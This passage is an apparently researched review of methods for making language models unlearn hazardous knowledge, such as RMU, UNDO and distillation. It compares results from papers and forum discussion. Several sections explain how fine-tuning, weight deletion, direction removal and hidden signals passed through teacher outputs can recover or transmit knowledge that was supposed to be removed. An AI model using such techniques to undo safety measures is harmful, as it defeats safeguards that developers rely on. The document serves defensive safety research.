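Starting from a random network appears to matter more than the distillation. In oracle matching, the original model and the random network learned from the same teacher with the same loss, but only the random network became hard to retrain. *RULER* (2026), a study of how to verify unlearning, reports a compatible result for Bad Teacher, an older method that trains the existing model to imitate a random network on the data to be forgotten. The resulting models passed tests of their outputs but kept significant traces of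 the data in their internal representations.

### RMU as the teacher

In arithmetic, distillation clearly slowed relearning compared with RMU alone, but the RMU student relearned faster than the students of the other two methods. Lee and colleagues attribute the faster relearning to the RMU teacher. The original model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction and 86.8% on multiplication and division. RMU lowered these scores to 62% and 6.8%, respectively, while entropy maximisation lowered them to 80% and 1.3%.

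Arithmetic answers are numbers rather than choices from four options, so random guessing scores close to zero. The published scores are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests that the test had 400 questions. If so, the RMU teacher still answered 27 multiplication and division questions correctly, while the other teacher answered five.

None of the eight learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried let RMU do as well as entropy maximisation at both keeping addition and subtraction and removing multiplication and division. At the lowest rate, RMU kept 76% on addition and subtraction but also 23% on multiplication and division. At a rate that cut multiplication and division to 2.5%, addition and subtraction fell to 44%.

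RMU was at least as weak in the language test. A higher loss in the table means worse predictions, so a good teacher has a high Korean loss and an English loss near its original value.

| Model | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| RMU, lowest learning rate | 5.46 | 7.27 |
| RMU, middle learning rate | 7.66 | 10.22 |
| RMU, highest learning rate | 9.85 | 11.28 |
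| Entropy maximisation, highest learning rate | 4.99 | 12.38 |

Even the mildest RMU setting raised the English loss by 0.53, so on a geometric average the model gave the correct English token only about 59% of the probability it had before. Entropy maximisation preserved about 95% of that probability. It also raised the Korean loss almost to 12.45, the value for a model that spreads its probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. RMU never raised the Korean loss that high, although a loss below 12.45 may partly reflect only how common different Korean characters are.

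These figures look much worse than RMU's results on Zephyr, where general knowledge fell by only a point or two. Lee and colleagues ran RMU on their language model with the steering coefficient and retain weight that Li and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr, which is 70 times as large. They also let RMU change layers 5 to 11, half of the network. Better tuning might produce a better teacher. A member of the team suspects instead that RMU only looks good on WMDP, where the forget texts are messy and don't isolate the hazardous knowledge well.

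RMU's loss is also poorly suited to distillation because it acts on activations, while the student receives only output probabilities. Entropy maximisation acts on those probabilities directly. A developer who plans to distil therefore has reason to choose the unlearning method whose outputs reveal the least, even if another method looks better on the usual tests.

The arithmetic result doesn't prove that leakage made the RMU student weaker, because the teachers differed in both scores. But damage to addition and subtraction should, if anything, make multiplication harder to relearn, so the surviving 6.8% is the more plausible cause. Training an RMU teacher to the same two scores as the entropy-maximisation teacher would settle the question.

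### Would the junk vector carry over?

Nothing in the KL loss specifically trains a fresh student to copy RMU's junk vector. The loss compares only output probabilities, and many different networks produce the same ones. Suppose someone rotated every vector in the teacher's residual stream and adjusted the weights that read from and write to the stream to compensate. The outputs would be identical, but the junk vector would point in a new direction. The outputs therefore don't determine where the student's junk vector points, or whether the student uses a fixed vector at all.

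The student must produce disrupted output on forget text and normal output elsewhere, so it may well learn its own switch between the two. In an RMU model, blocking the junk activations exposes a signal that the earlier layers learned when the model was trained to predict hazardous text. The student is never trained to predict that text, so blocking its switch should expose little.

This is an inference from the form of the loss. Lee and colleagues tested only relearning attacks, and no published study appears to have run a direction-removal test on a student distilled from an RMU model. The inference also depends on the student starting as a fresh network. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied language models that pick up a teacher's preference, such as a liking for owls, from unrelated text. The teacher's preference was close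 to a single vector added to its activations, and the student learned a vector aligned with it. Outputs alone can evidently pass on a direction when the two networks have similar internal representations. A student that started as a copy of the RMU model might therefore acquire much the same junk as its teacher.

### What the teacher's outputs can give away

The student can also learn some of the knowledge the teacher was meant to unlearn. For example, a teacher that has imperfectly unlearned multiplication might respond to "7 × 8 =" by giving 10% probability to the word "the", 5% to 56 and less than 1% to every other number. The teacher would fail a test that checks only its most likely token, but the student trains on the whole distribution, in which 56 is by far the most likely number. Thousands of such examples could teach the student the multiplication table.

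RMU probably leaves traces of this kind, because the noise it adds usually doesn't cancel the original signal, and the later layers process both. The better-than-chance answers from Jang and colleagues' RMU model may be one example.

Text outside the forget domain can leak knowledge too. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Lee and colleagues, discusses the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of which is secret. Even if a developer deletes every sentence that mentions the secret city, a harmless sentence about the other data centre still contains the words "the company's data centre is in". A teacher that has learned both locations will give both cities a high probability after those words, so the student learns the secret from a sentence that doesn't mention it.

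In a preliminary experiment, the team removed the forget data from the distillation text instead of unlearning the teacher, and the student still did well on the forget data. The experiment used simple children's stories, in which forget and retain passages probably looked much alike. The same approach worked with Korean and English, which look completely different.

Unlearning the teacher first doesn't always prevent the leak. In another experiment with children's stories, the team made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student was still vulnerable to relearning, which the team says data filtering would have prevented. This is the most worrying result for hazardous knowledge because harmful and harmless biology share most of their vocabulary and many of their sentences, which makes them more like stories with and without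 trees than like Korean and English.

Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author, suggested in the comments that unlearning the teacher with RMU might do little to stop such leaks. As he understands it, an RMU model outputs noise when it detects hazardous text and otherwise behaves like the original. Distilling it would then amount to filtering the training text with RMU's detector, and the student would still learn anything the original model would reveal on text the detector misses. He was only about 60% confident in this. He singled out RMU because he believed he understood it better than other methods, and he would have guessed that in arithmetic, students distilled from RMU models resisted relearning better than students distilled from models unlearned with other methods, not worse. A member of the team replied that small differences in the model's predictions on harmless text probably matter a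 good deal, but neither side had tested this.

RMU's retain term penalises any change to the activations on ordinary text, which supports Roger's point. The point probably holds for Zephyr, where RMU changed general performance very little. It fits Lee and colleagues' own RMU models less well, because those models' predictions on English had changed considerably.

Lee and colleagues left all the forget-domain text in the distillation data, so half of the training text for the student in the language experiment was Korean. Those passages trained the student to produce the teacher's disrupted output, but they also exposed it to the teacher's output in the contexts where incomplete suppression shows most. Filtering them out might reduce that leak, but it would require the labels that the method is meant to avoid and would not stop leaks from ordinary text.

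### Hidden signals between networks

Preferences can also pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one of their experiments, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and has a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student that starts from the same weights then learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. With three extra outputs, the student classified more than half of real digits correctly, although it had never seen one.

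The shared starting point explains much of this. Let both networks start from weights $\theta_0$, let the teacher's training change them by $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a small $\Delta$, the outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, and one step of training to match them changes the student's weights by $\eta\,J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

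$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher is guaranteed not to move away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. This guarantee does not hold if the two networks start from different weights.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that Unlearn-and-Distill works because hidden traits pass only between networks with the same initialisation, so a freshly initialised student can't inherit them from its teacher. A developer can at least avoid a shared initialisation simply by not reusing the original model's random seed.

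Later work has weakened the explanation. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that teacher and student don't need closely matched initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small language models a preference for a particular animal and distilled them into others. When students trained on lists of numbers written by the teacher, a shared starting model still mattered a great deal. Among Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's starting model acquired more of the preference than any control student. Only 19% did so when the initialisation and the order of the training data both differed, and the typical gain in those cases was 0.8 percentage points instead of 35.

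When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, as they do in Unlearn-and-Distill, the preference also passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for matching pairs. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and then removed animal names from the loss. This nearly eliminated transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, so the signal between these models seems to have been mainly the raised probability of the animal's own name in unrelated text. A developer can check an unlearned teacher for a similar signal by measuring how much probability it gives to hazardous terms in ordinary passages.

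A fresh student may be harder to influence at first. Pythia models at step 2,000 of 143,000 in their training acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but by step 4,000 they could acquire the preference. Unlearn-and-Distill trains the student fully, so this early resistance probably gives little lasting protection.

A liking for an animal is also much simpler to pass on than knowledge of virology. Blank and colleagues could account for preferences with one vector, but this was not enough for the digit classifier. When they trained only the terms that add a constant vector at each layer, the student's accuracy stayed close to 10%, which is chance. None of these studies tested whether unlearned knowledge passes to a student, so for now subliminal learning is more a reason to run that test than evidence that distillation fails.

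### What it costs

Lee and colleagues trained each student on the same text, and for the same number of updates, as the original model. Distillation therefore takes about as much compute as training the model again, plus the compute needed to run the teacher on every token. As a rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much compute as running the model once, so the teacher adds roughly a third. Training a model on filtered data avoids this extra compute. A reader of the team's post had expected distillation to need only about 10% of the original compute. The team was surprised too, and suggested that better distillation settings might speed it up, or that their original models had trained for an unusually short time.

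Unlearning followed by distillation needs fewer labels than data filtering. Filtering requires a developer to decide which of the training texts are hazardous, while the unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the training data. Roger disputes that this is an advantage, because a developer could train a classifier on the same few examples and use it to label the rest. The team replied that unlearning acts on what the model does, so a developer can check the result and adjust it before distillation. With filtering, the developer learns what the model can do only after training it. The reply is weaker for RMU, because a model that looks harmless in such a check may still have a good deal of information in its output probabilities.

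Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones would need little extra compute to unlearn the teacher first. For others, the compute needed grows with the size of the original training run. Google trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, on two trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as Lee and colleagues used to train their own language model. To remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues distilled into a partly damaged copy instead of a fresh network.

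## Can a partly damaged copy replace the fresh network?

A fresh student has to relearn everything from its teacher, including harmless knowledge already in the unlearned model's weights. UNDO is meant to avoid some of this work by starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. In small models built for the purpose, heavy damage followed by distillation made the models about as resistant to relearning as data filtering did, and took fewer training steps. In the one test that involved RMU, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by about five points, and methods that need less compute offered a similar trade-off.

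### How UNDO damages the weights

Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model. They then copy the result and change every weight in the copy:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\beta\,N$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old weight to remove. $N$ is a random number like those developers use to initialize a new network, and the noise scale $\beta$ makes $N$ larger or smaller.

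Take a single weight of 0.05, a random draw of −0.04 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. With mild damage ($\alpha = 0.2$), the new weight is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.04) = 0.04 - 0.0008 = 0.0392$$

With heavy damage ($\alpha = 0.8$), it is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times (-0.04) = 0.01 - 0.0032 = 0.0068$$

The weight keeps four fifths of its value in the first case and one fifth in the second. The noise hardly matters under mild damage, but under heavy damage it cancels about a third of what is left. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, none of the old weights remain and the student is a fresh network. If $\beta$ is 0, the formula only shrinks the weights.

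### Repair and the stopping rule

The damaged copy (the student) then learns to match the output probabilities of the unlearned model (the teacher), using the same loss that trains a fresh network. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass through the original training data, whichever comes first. A lightly damaged student usually reaches 95% sooner, which is how UNDO saves compute.

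The rule allows the student to lose some ability beyond what unlearning already removed. In the arithmetic test, the original model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction and the unlearned teacher scored 79.5%, so a student could stop at about 75.5%. The language test uses loss to measure performance, and the rule seems to allow a loss 5% higher than the teacher's. The student would then give the correct English token about 78% of the probability the teacher gave it.

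### What more robustness costs

Lee and colleagues measure an UNDO model's robustness by placing it on a scale between the unlearned model and the data-filtered one:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is each model's performance on the removed skill under the relearning attack. If the attack brought $P$ to 80% for the unlearned model, 50% for the data-filtered model and 65% for the UNDO model, robustness would be 50%.

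The experiments covered eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. More damage made the models more robust in both tests but lengthened the repair. When the skill to remove was Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, UNDO gave a meaningful benefit only when $\alpha$ was 0.55 or more.

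The noise scale $\beta$ had much less effect. Lee and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 1 in the language test and found that noise could help when $\alpha$ was only 0.1. At most higher values of $\alpha$, the exact amount of noise made little difference, and small values of $\beta$ typically did as well as 1 or better. They conclude that the important thing is to damage the whole network, and that shrinking the weights can do this without any noise.

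Lee and colleagues claim that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of data filtering with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. However, their compute curves count training steps, and a distillation step takes about a third more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to run. In the arithmetic test, both kinds of training used the same batch size, so 60–80% of the steps would be about 80–107% of the compute. The language test used smaller batches for distillation (240 passages instead of 400), so the step count overstates UNDO's compute there.

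All of these results come from the two small synthetic models, with a teacher unlearned by entropy maximisation rather than RMU. RMU made a worse teacher in both settings, so a student repaired by an RMU teacher might need more damage to become equally robust, or might never reach that robustness because the teacher's outputs reveal too much of the knowledge it was meant to unlearn.

Fabien Roger called the results underwhelming in the comments on Lee and colleagues' post. He had hoped that 1% of the original training compute might give nearly perfect robustness. On his reading of the curves, 50% robustness takes about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". The team agreed that this was a lot of compute, but replied that no such trade-off between compute and robustness had existed before and that AI companies may have faster ways to distil.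 Roger later accepted that a small UNDO run could be a useful trial before a full distillation. UNDO would then reduce the risk of the full distillation rather than replace it.

### Comparison with other defences

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with three other defences on the synthetic tasks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights that stay unlearned after small changes. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of unwanted material towards noise. UNDIAL uses distillation but leaves the starting weights undamaged. The UNDO models used an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the entropy-maximisation teacher.

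Several methods looked good before any attack. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection after 40 steps of relearning, and still more after 500, while UNDO prevented more of the removed skill from being relearned for a given level of retained ability. Lee and colleagues tried eight strengths of SAM and eight settings of RepNoise, so poor settings probably don't explain the gap.

But UNDO used far more compute than the other defences, which are forms of fine-tuning. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, it needed about 35% of the original training data in the language test and 20% in arithmetic. The comparison shows that using this much compute gives protection the other methods lack, but not which method would be best for a developer with little compute.

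### The test on RMU

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and WMDP. They made separate models unlearn biology and cybersecurity, by RMU or entropy maximisation, and then applied UNDO with an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and a $\beta$ of 0, so the damage step only multiplied every weight by 0.75.

Lee and colleagues used RMU to change layers 10 to 15 with a steering coefficient of 80, whereas Li and colleagues changed three layers of Zephyr with a coefficient of 6.5. Lee and colleagues also had another language model rewrite the forget and retain texts as questions and answers. The original texts differed in many ways unrelated to hazard, so a model could learn to tell them apart without learning what it was supposed to forget. After the rewrite, the main difference was subject matter. The retain set was half questions and answers and half Wikipedia text.

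They unlearned each subject at three strengths and used the version that kept the most general knowledge as UNDO's teacher. This is sensible because the student will lose more ability during the damage and repair. But the teacher's outputs may also have retained more of the knowledge it was meant to forget, as usually happens with gentler unlearning.

The attacks were fairly demanding. The paper counts seven settings but lists eight, each run at several learning rates. Most trained the model on equal parts of the forget and retain material, either in its original form or as questions and answers. In the others, half of the training data was Wikipedia text and the rest was questions and answers from both sets. Some attacks used longer passages, and some shrank the model's weights by 5% before training. Lee and colleagues ran every setting on UNDO, ran the most promising ones on all four seeds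 of every method, and reported the attack that did best against each. UNDO's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a less thorough search for attacks on it.

UNDO made both the RMU models and the entropy-maximisation models slower to relearn biology and cybersecurity. The paper plots the WMDP accuracies, averaged over the four seeds, but does not tabulate them, so there is no exact recovery fraction to compare with those for other repairs.

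RepNoise held up better than other defences against some attacks, but was much more susceptible to the attack that began by shrinking the weights. A developer who had tested RepNoise only by ordinary fine-tuning would have overestimated its robustness.

### The price in general knowledge

In the Gemma test, the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average (apparently in percentage points). Lee and colleagues also report what happened when they increased the damage and repaired the model with the same amount of text:

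| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

UNDO clearly led on the synthetic tasks with the damage level set to 0.6, but at that level the repaired Gemma model scored no better than chance. The test on hazardous knowledge therefore had to use much milder damage, in a range where UNDO had helped with Korean but not meaningfully with arithmetic.

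The loss of general knowledge matters because nearly any unlearning method can be made more robust by letting it damage the model more. When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy after relearning against MMLU, UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but RMU, entropy maximisation, SAM and RepNoise offered similar trade-offs. A developer willing to give up five points of MMLU could apparently get about as much resistance to relearning from one of those methods, without the distillation. Lee and colleagues applied SAM and RepNoise only on top of entropy maximisation, so their test doesn't compare UNDO with SAM as a repair for RMU.

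### Was the model undertrained?

Lee and colleagues blame the weaker result on too little repair. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion Google trained it on. They also lacked Google's training data, so they used educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and chatbot conversations, which may not have covered everything the original model had learned. They expect that a company with its own training data and more compute could use a higher $\alpha$ and still recover the lost ability.

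The synthetic results make this plausible. If Gemma needed the same share of its training data as the small models did at an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what it received. The actual runs took about seven hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. At that speed, the longer repair would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 hours on one chip, or four to seven days on a hundred. Many academic groups could not run this, but a company that trains models of this kind could. The computation required would grow steeply for larger models, and nobody knows whether they would need the same share of their data.

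One could test this explanation by repairing copies of Gemma with 300 million, 3 billion and 30 billion tokens, at several values of $\alpha$, and attacking each one in the same way. If undertraining is the problem, MMLU scores should recover with more tokens while hazardous knowledge stays hard to relearn. If hazardous knowledge recovers along with MMLU, the resistance came largely from the unrepaired damage. Repeating the experiment on a model with public training data, such as Pythia, would separate the effect of too little text from the effect of the wrong text.

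Until then, the Gemma result applies most directly to repairs that use little compute. The experiment used far less than the 1% of training compute that Roger had in mind, and at that scale UNDO provided some resistance to relearning but no clear advantage over competing methods.

### General damage or selective removal?

UNDO damages the network unselectively, shrinking the weights that support hazardous biology by the same proportion as those that support French grammar. Any selectivity has to come from the teacher's outputs and the text used for the repair.

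In the Gemma test, that text came from general sources, and none of it was chosen to cover the forget set. Training on it would restore skills that ordinary articles and conversations use often, but would tend to leave knowledge they rarely mention damaged. That includes hazardous virology, along with a great deal of obscure, harmless knowledge. UNDO could therefore make hazardous knowledge harder to relearn even if the unlearning step did nothing, because the repair didn't restore it.

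Lee and colleagues don't report a control that would show how much of the benefit comes from general damage. They could damage and repair the original Gemma model without unlearning it first, bring its WMDP score down to that of the UNDO models, and then run the same attacks. If it relearned as slowly as the UNDO models, general damage would be the main cause.

General damage explains less of the synthetic results. In those experiments, the stopping rule required the students to recover most of the teacher's ability. The repair text included Korean passages, or multiplication and division, but the students were trained to match the teacher's outputs on that text, which gave them almost no information for relearning the removed skill. The damaged networks might still learn everything more slowly. Training them on an unrelated new skill would test this, much as *Not All Change Is Damage* did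 for UMU.

When $\beta$ is 0, anyone can undo the shrinking by dividing the damaged weights by 0.75, which recovers the unlearned model apart from rounding errors. By Deeb and Roger's definition, then, this kind of damage removes no information. Any information that is lost must be lost during distillation, as training settles the network into weights that work at their new scale. Distillation used only 300 million tokens, so much of the old arrangement may well survive. The reported attacks included shrinking the weights further but not enlarging them. Enlarging them would be a natural test of whether the finished student still contains a scaled-down copy of the unlearned model.

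RMU's junk vector could survive in the same way. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by 0.75 shortens it without changing its direction, and repairing the student on ordinary text would probably do little to alter a mechanism that fires mainly on hazardous text. Unlike a fresh student, which has no old signal for the junk to cover, a damaged copy may have both the signal and the junk, in which case a direction-removal test could recover some of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only relearning and that UNDO might be vulnerable to other ways of drawing out a capability.

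In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee treats damage as necessary for robust unlearning but not sufficient. Damaging a model by some percentage may not remove a capability, and the amount required probably depends on the model's size, how long it was trained and the capability itself. A developer still has to restore the wanted abilities and then check that the unwanted one does not return. On this view, a value of $\alpha$ that works for Korean in a small model may not work for virology in a large one.

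### Aiming the noise

If most of the compute goes into repairing harmless knowledge, damaging less of that knowledge should reduce the total. Roger guessed that better-placed noise could bring it down to 1% of the original training compute. Another reader of Lee and colleagues' post suggested using interpretability methods to find the weights that contribute most to the harmful behaviour and adding noise mainly there. The reader argued that this search would only have to be better than choosing weights at random. A third reader, who works on unlearning, reported that making updates more selective had been more fruitful than anything else they had tried.

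The team thought the idea promising and replied that its success would depend on how broad the target capability is and how widely it is spread across the network's weights. Recall of individual facts often depends on a fairly small part of a network, which makes it a good candidate. Deception would be a bad one because it combines several abilities that a useful model also needs, such as keeping track of the truth and of what other people believe. Hazardous biology probably falls between these. A single fact about a pathogen may be easy to locate, but the skill of planning an experiment overlaps heavily with legitimate science.

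This view is more optimistic than Lee's argument against robust, low-compute removal in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The two positions are compatible if targeted noise works for narrow facts and fails for broad skills. The paper's experiments test neither condition.

Aiming noise at an RMU model also risks breaking the disruption while leaving the hazardous knowledge intact. The weights that most affect the model's behaviour on hazardous text include those that produce the junk, and Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's lost biology accuracy by deleting a small, well-chosen set of weights. A developer would do better to find the weights that hold the knowledge in the original model, before applying RMU, and aim the noise at them.

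Another reader asked whether several rounds of light damage and repair would beat one heavy round. Lee and colleagues had tried this informally and found that a single round was faster for the same total noise or robustness. They also explored matching the teacher's activations instead of its outputs. That would be a poor choice with an RMU teacher if the repair text included hazardous passages, because the student would learn to reproduce the junk vector directly.

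### Distillation without the damage

Some later work uses distillation without first damaging the student. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) use the original model as the teacher and instruct it to behave as though it had never learned the subject. The student starts from the same weights and learns to respond as the teacher does, but without the instruction. It matches the teacher's raw scores for only the top candidate tokens, which may let less knowledge leak through unlikely ones. Training takes only 200 questions for each WMDP subject, plus 100 question-and-answer pairs on ordinary topics.

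Zhong and colleagues report that *DUET* balances forgetting and general ability better than earlier methods, including RMU, and resists prompts designed to reverse the unlearning. *DUET* needs far less compute than UNDO, but its student starts as an undamaged copy of a model that has the knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment, a student of that kind quickly relearned the missing skill despite its near-perfect outputs. Resistance to prompts is therefore weak evidence that *DUET* would protect published weights against fine-tuning.

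## How do the fixes fare under the same strong attacks?

Most of the evidence for the fixes comes from the teams that proposed them, and each team chose its own attacks. The few comparisons that test several defences against the same attacks include only one of the main fixes for RMU, latent adversarial training (RMU-LAT), which resisted the attacks no better than plain RMU. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost biology accuracy in every model that could still write fluently. Models trained from scratch without the hazardous texts withstood fine-tuning far longer than any other models.

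### Eight methods and eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run, added one model released by another team, and attacked all 65.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself. One perturbed the token embeddings, one perturbed the activations at layer 5, and one deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least. The last three fine-tuned the model. One trained all the weights on biology papers, and the other two trained small added matrices (a method called LoRA, which needs less compute), one on biology papers and one on Wikipedia. Each prompt or perturbation had to work on every question, so it could hardly supply the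 individual answers.

One of the eight methods, circuit breaking, is closely related to RMU. It pushes each activation on hazardous text to a right angle with its original direction, rather than toward a fixed vector as RMU does. The table gives WMDP-Biology accuracy for seven of the methods. MT-Bench grades written answers out of 10, and the recovery fractions are calculated from the published scores.

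| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction (tampering) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
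| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

RMU-LAT started six points above plain RMU and ended seven points above it after the best tampering attack, which restored 32 points to RMU-LAT and 31 to RMU. In an earlier test by Sheshadri and colleagues, the two models regained 18.0 and 18.4 points, although RMU-LAT started lower there. The two tests used different base models, and in both, RMU-LAT's adversary made almost no difference to the number of points regained. The starting scores deserve less weight because the table shows only the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability. At least two of the paper's authors, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also worked on RMU-LAT, so a bias against it is unlikely.

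Among the models that could still write well, plain RMU had the lowest accuracy after tampering. It also wrote slightly worse than the others, so general damage may explain some of its resistance.

Nobody seems to have tested two repairs on RMU itself, dropping the fixed vector and spreading the changes over many layers. Circuit breaking does both, so its result is the closest available evidence. The circuit-breaking model resisted prompt attacks better than any other fluent model, but tampering recovered 91% of the lost accuracy.

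### How little fine-tuning it took

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo these methods within 16 steps. They also list runs of up to 50 steps on 400 texts, so some of the scores above may come from runs of more than 16 steps.

Their shortest attack made a single update to the weights, calculated from 64 papers on harmless biology, and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This result is more revealing because one update on harmless papers can't have taught a model much virology. The attack also needed much less computation than one of the prompt searches, which had to run the model up to 25,600 times.

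The five prompt attacks were also largely redundant. Across the 65 models, the success of any one correlated strongly with the success of any other (0.78 to 0.97), so surviving all five is little more evidence of a robust defence than surviving one. Fine-tuning was a more reliable guide to the worst case. The more effective of the two kinds, LoRA or all weights, recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

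This helps to explain a more favourable recent result for RMU. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that the strongest jailbreak raised the biology accuracy of an RMU version of Llama-3-8B only from 25.0% to 28.1%, compared with a rise from 26.1% to 60.1% for SimNPO. The paper describes RMU's erasure as robust, but jailbreaks change only the prompt. RMU also did fairly well against prompts in the table above, before tampering raised its accuracy to 57%. In addition, RMU's accuracy on harmless questions close to the hazardous subject fell by 51%, while MMLU fell by only about 1%, so some of the resistance probably comes from damage to the whole subject.

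### A second comparison of RMU and RMU-LAT

The benchmark by Fan and colleagues, which found no consistent gain from adding LAT to RMU, used a longer attack of 100 steps, with four forget-set texts per step and one learning rate. It also tested written answers. Before any attack, a classifier judged that 70% of the original model's answers contained the correct one, compared with 16% for RMU and 21% for RMU-LAT. The 95% confidence intervals for RMU and RMU-LAT do not overlap, so RMU-LAT seems to have revealed the correct answer slightly more often.

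Fan and colleagues suggest that LAT protects a model only against changes very close to those it was trained on. They plotted how the forget loss changes as the weights move in different directions, and the surface was smooth for TAR and irregular for RMU-LAT. This would fit their explanation, but a plot of a few directions can't show how the loss behaves across billions of dimensions.

They also repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model. RMU lowered its biology accuracy to 32%, and relearning on forget-set text raised it to 79%. Accuracy stayed between 32% and 36% after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and was 29% after compressing the weights to four bits each. RMU may therefore survive much of what ordinary users do to a downloaded model but fail against someone trying to recover the knowledge.

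### Circuit breaking against ten thousand steps

A determined adversary could run longer attacks than any of these. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text from the WMDP forget set. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

They first trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, and this filter removed about 8% of the main training set. They then applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to both kinds of model. These defences were fairly thorough, since circuit breaking trained adapters at six layers spread through the network and the LAT adversary perturbed the same six. In RMU-LAT, the adversary had helped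 only when applied just before the single target layer.

O'Brien and colleagues found that spreading the adversary out with LAT made little difference to how well circuit breaking performed, except that it tended to help against some prompt attacks. Filtering the training data gave more than ten times as much resistance to fine-tuning as existing methods applied after training. The difference was clearest when the attackers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which was not chosen for hazardous biology. This quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, with or without LAT, but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

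Circuit breaking still helped when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtered models could read the passage and answer correctly unless they also had circuit breaking. But an attacker who combined fine-tuning with such a passage defeated every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

The long attack consisted of only four runs, two on all the weights and two with LoRA, all at the same learning rate. Deeb and Roger had shown that whether a defence appears to work can depend on the learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might recover more, and that 10,000 steps is not very many for somebody who can already run 100. They expect getting good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

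### What does an ignorant model score?

The filtered models also provide a measured score for a model that never learned the material, which most studies of RMU lack. On the full set of biology questions, the two filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, well above 25%, while the unfiltered model scored 52.8%.

Much of this comes from how the questions are written. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models only the answer options, without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 items. On the remaining 868, the filtered models scored about 34%, and the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. Some of the filtered models' remaining margin over chance (25%) may come from knowledge that slipped past the filter.

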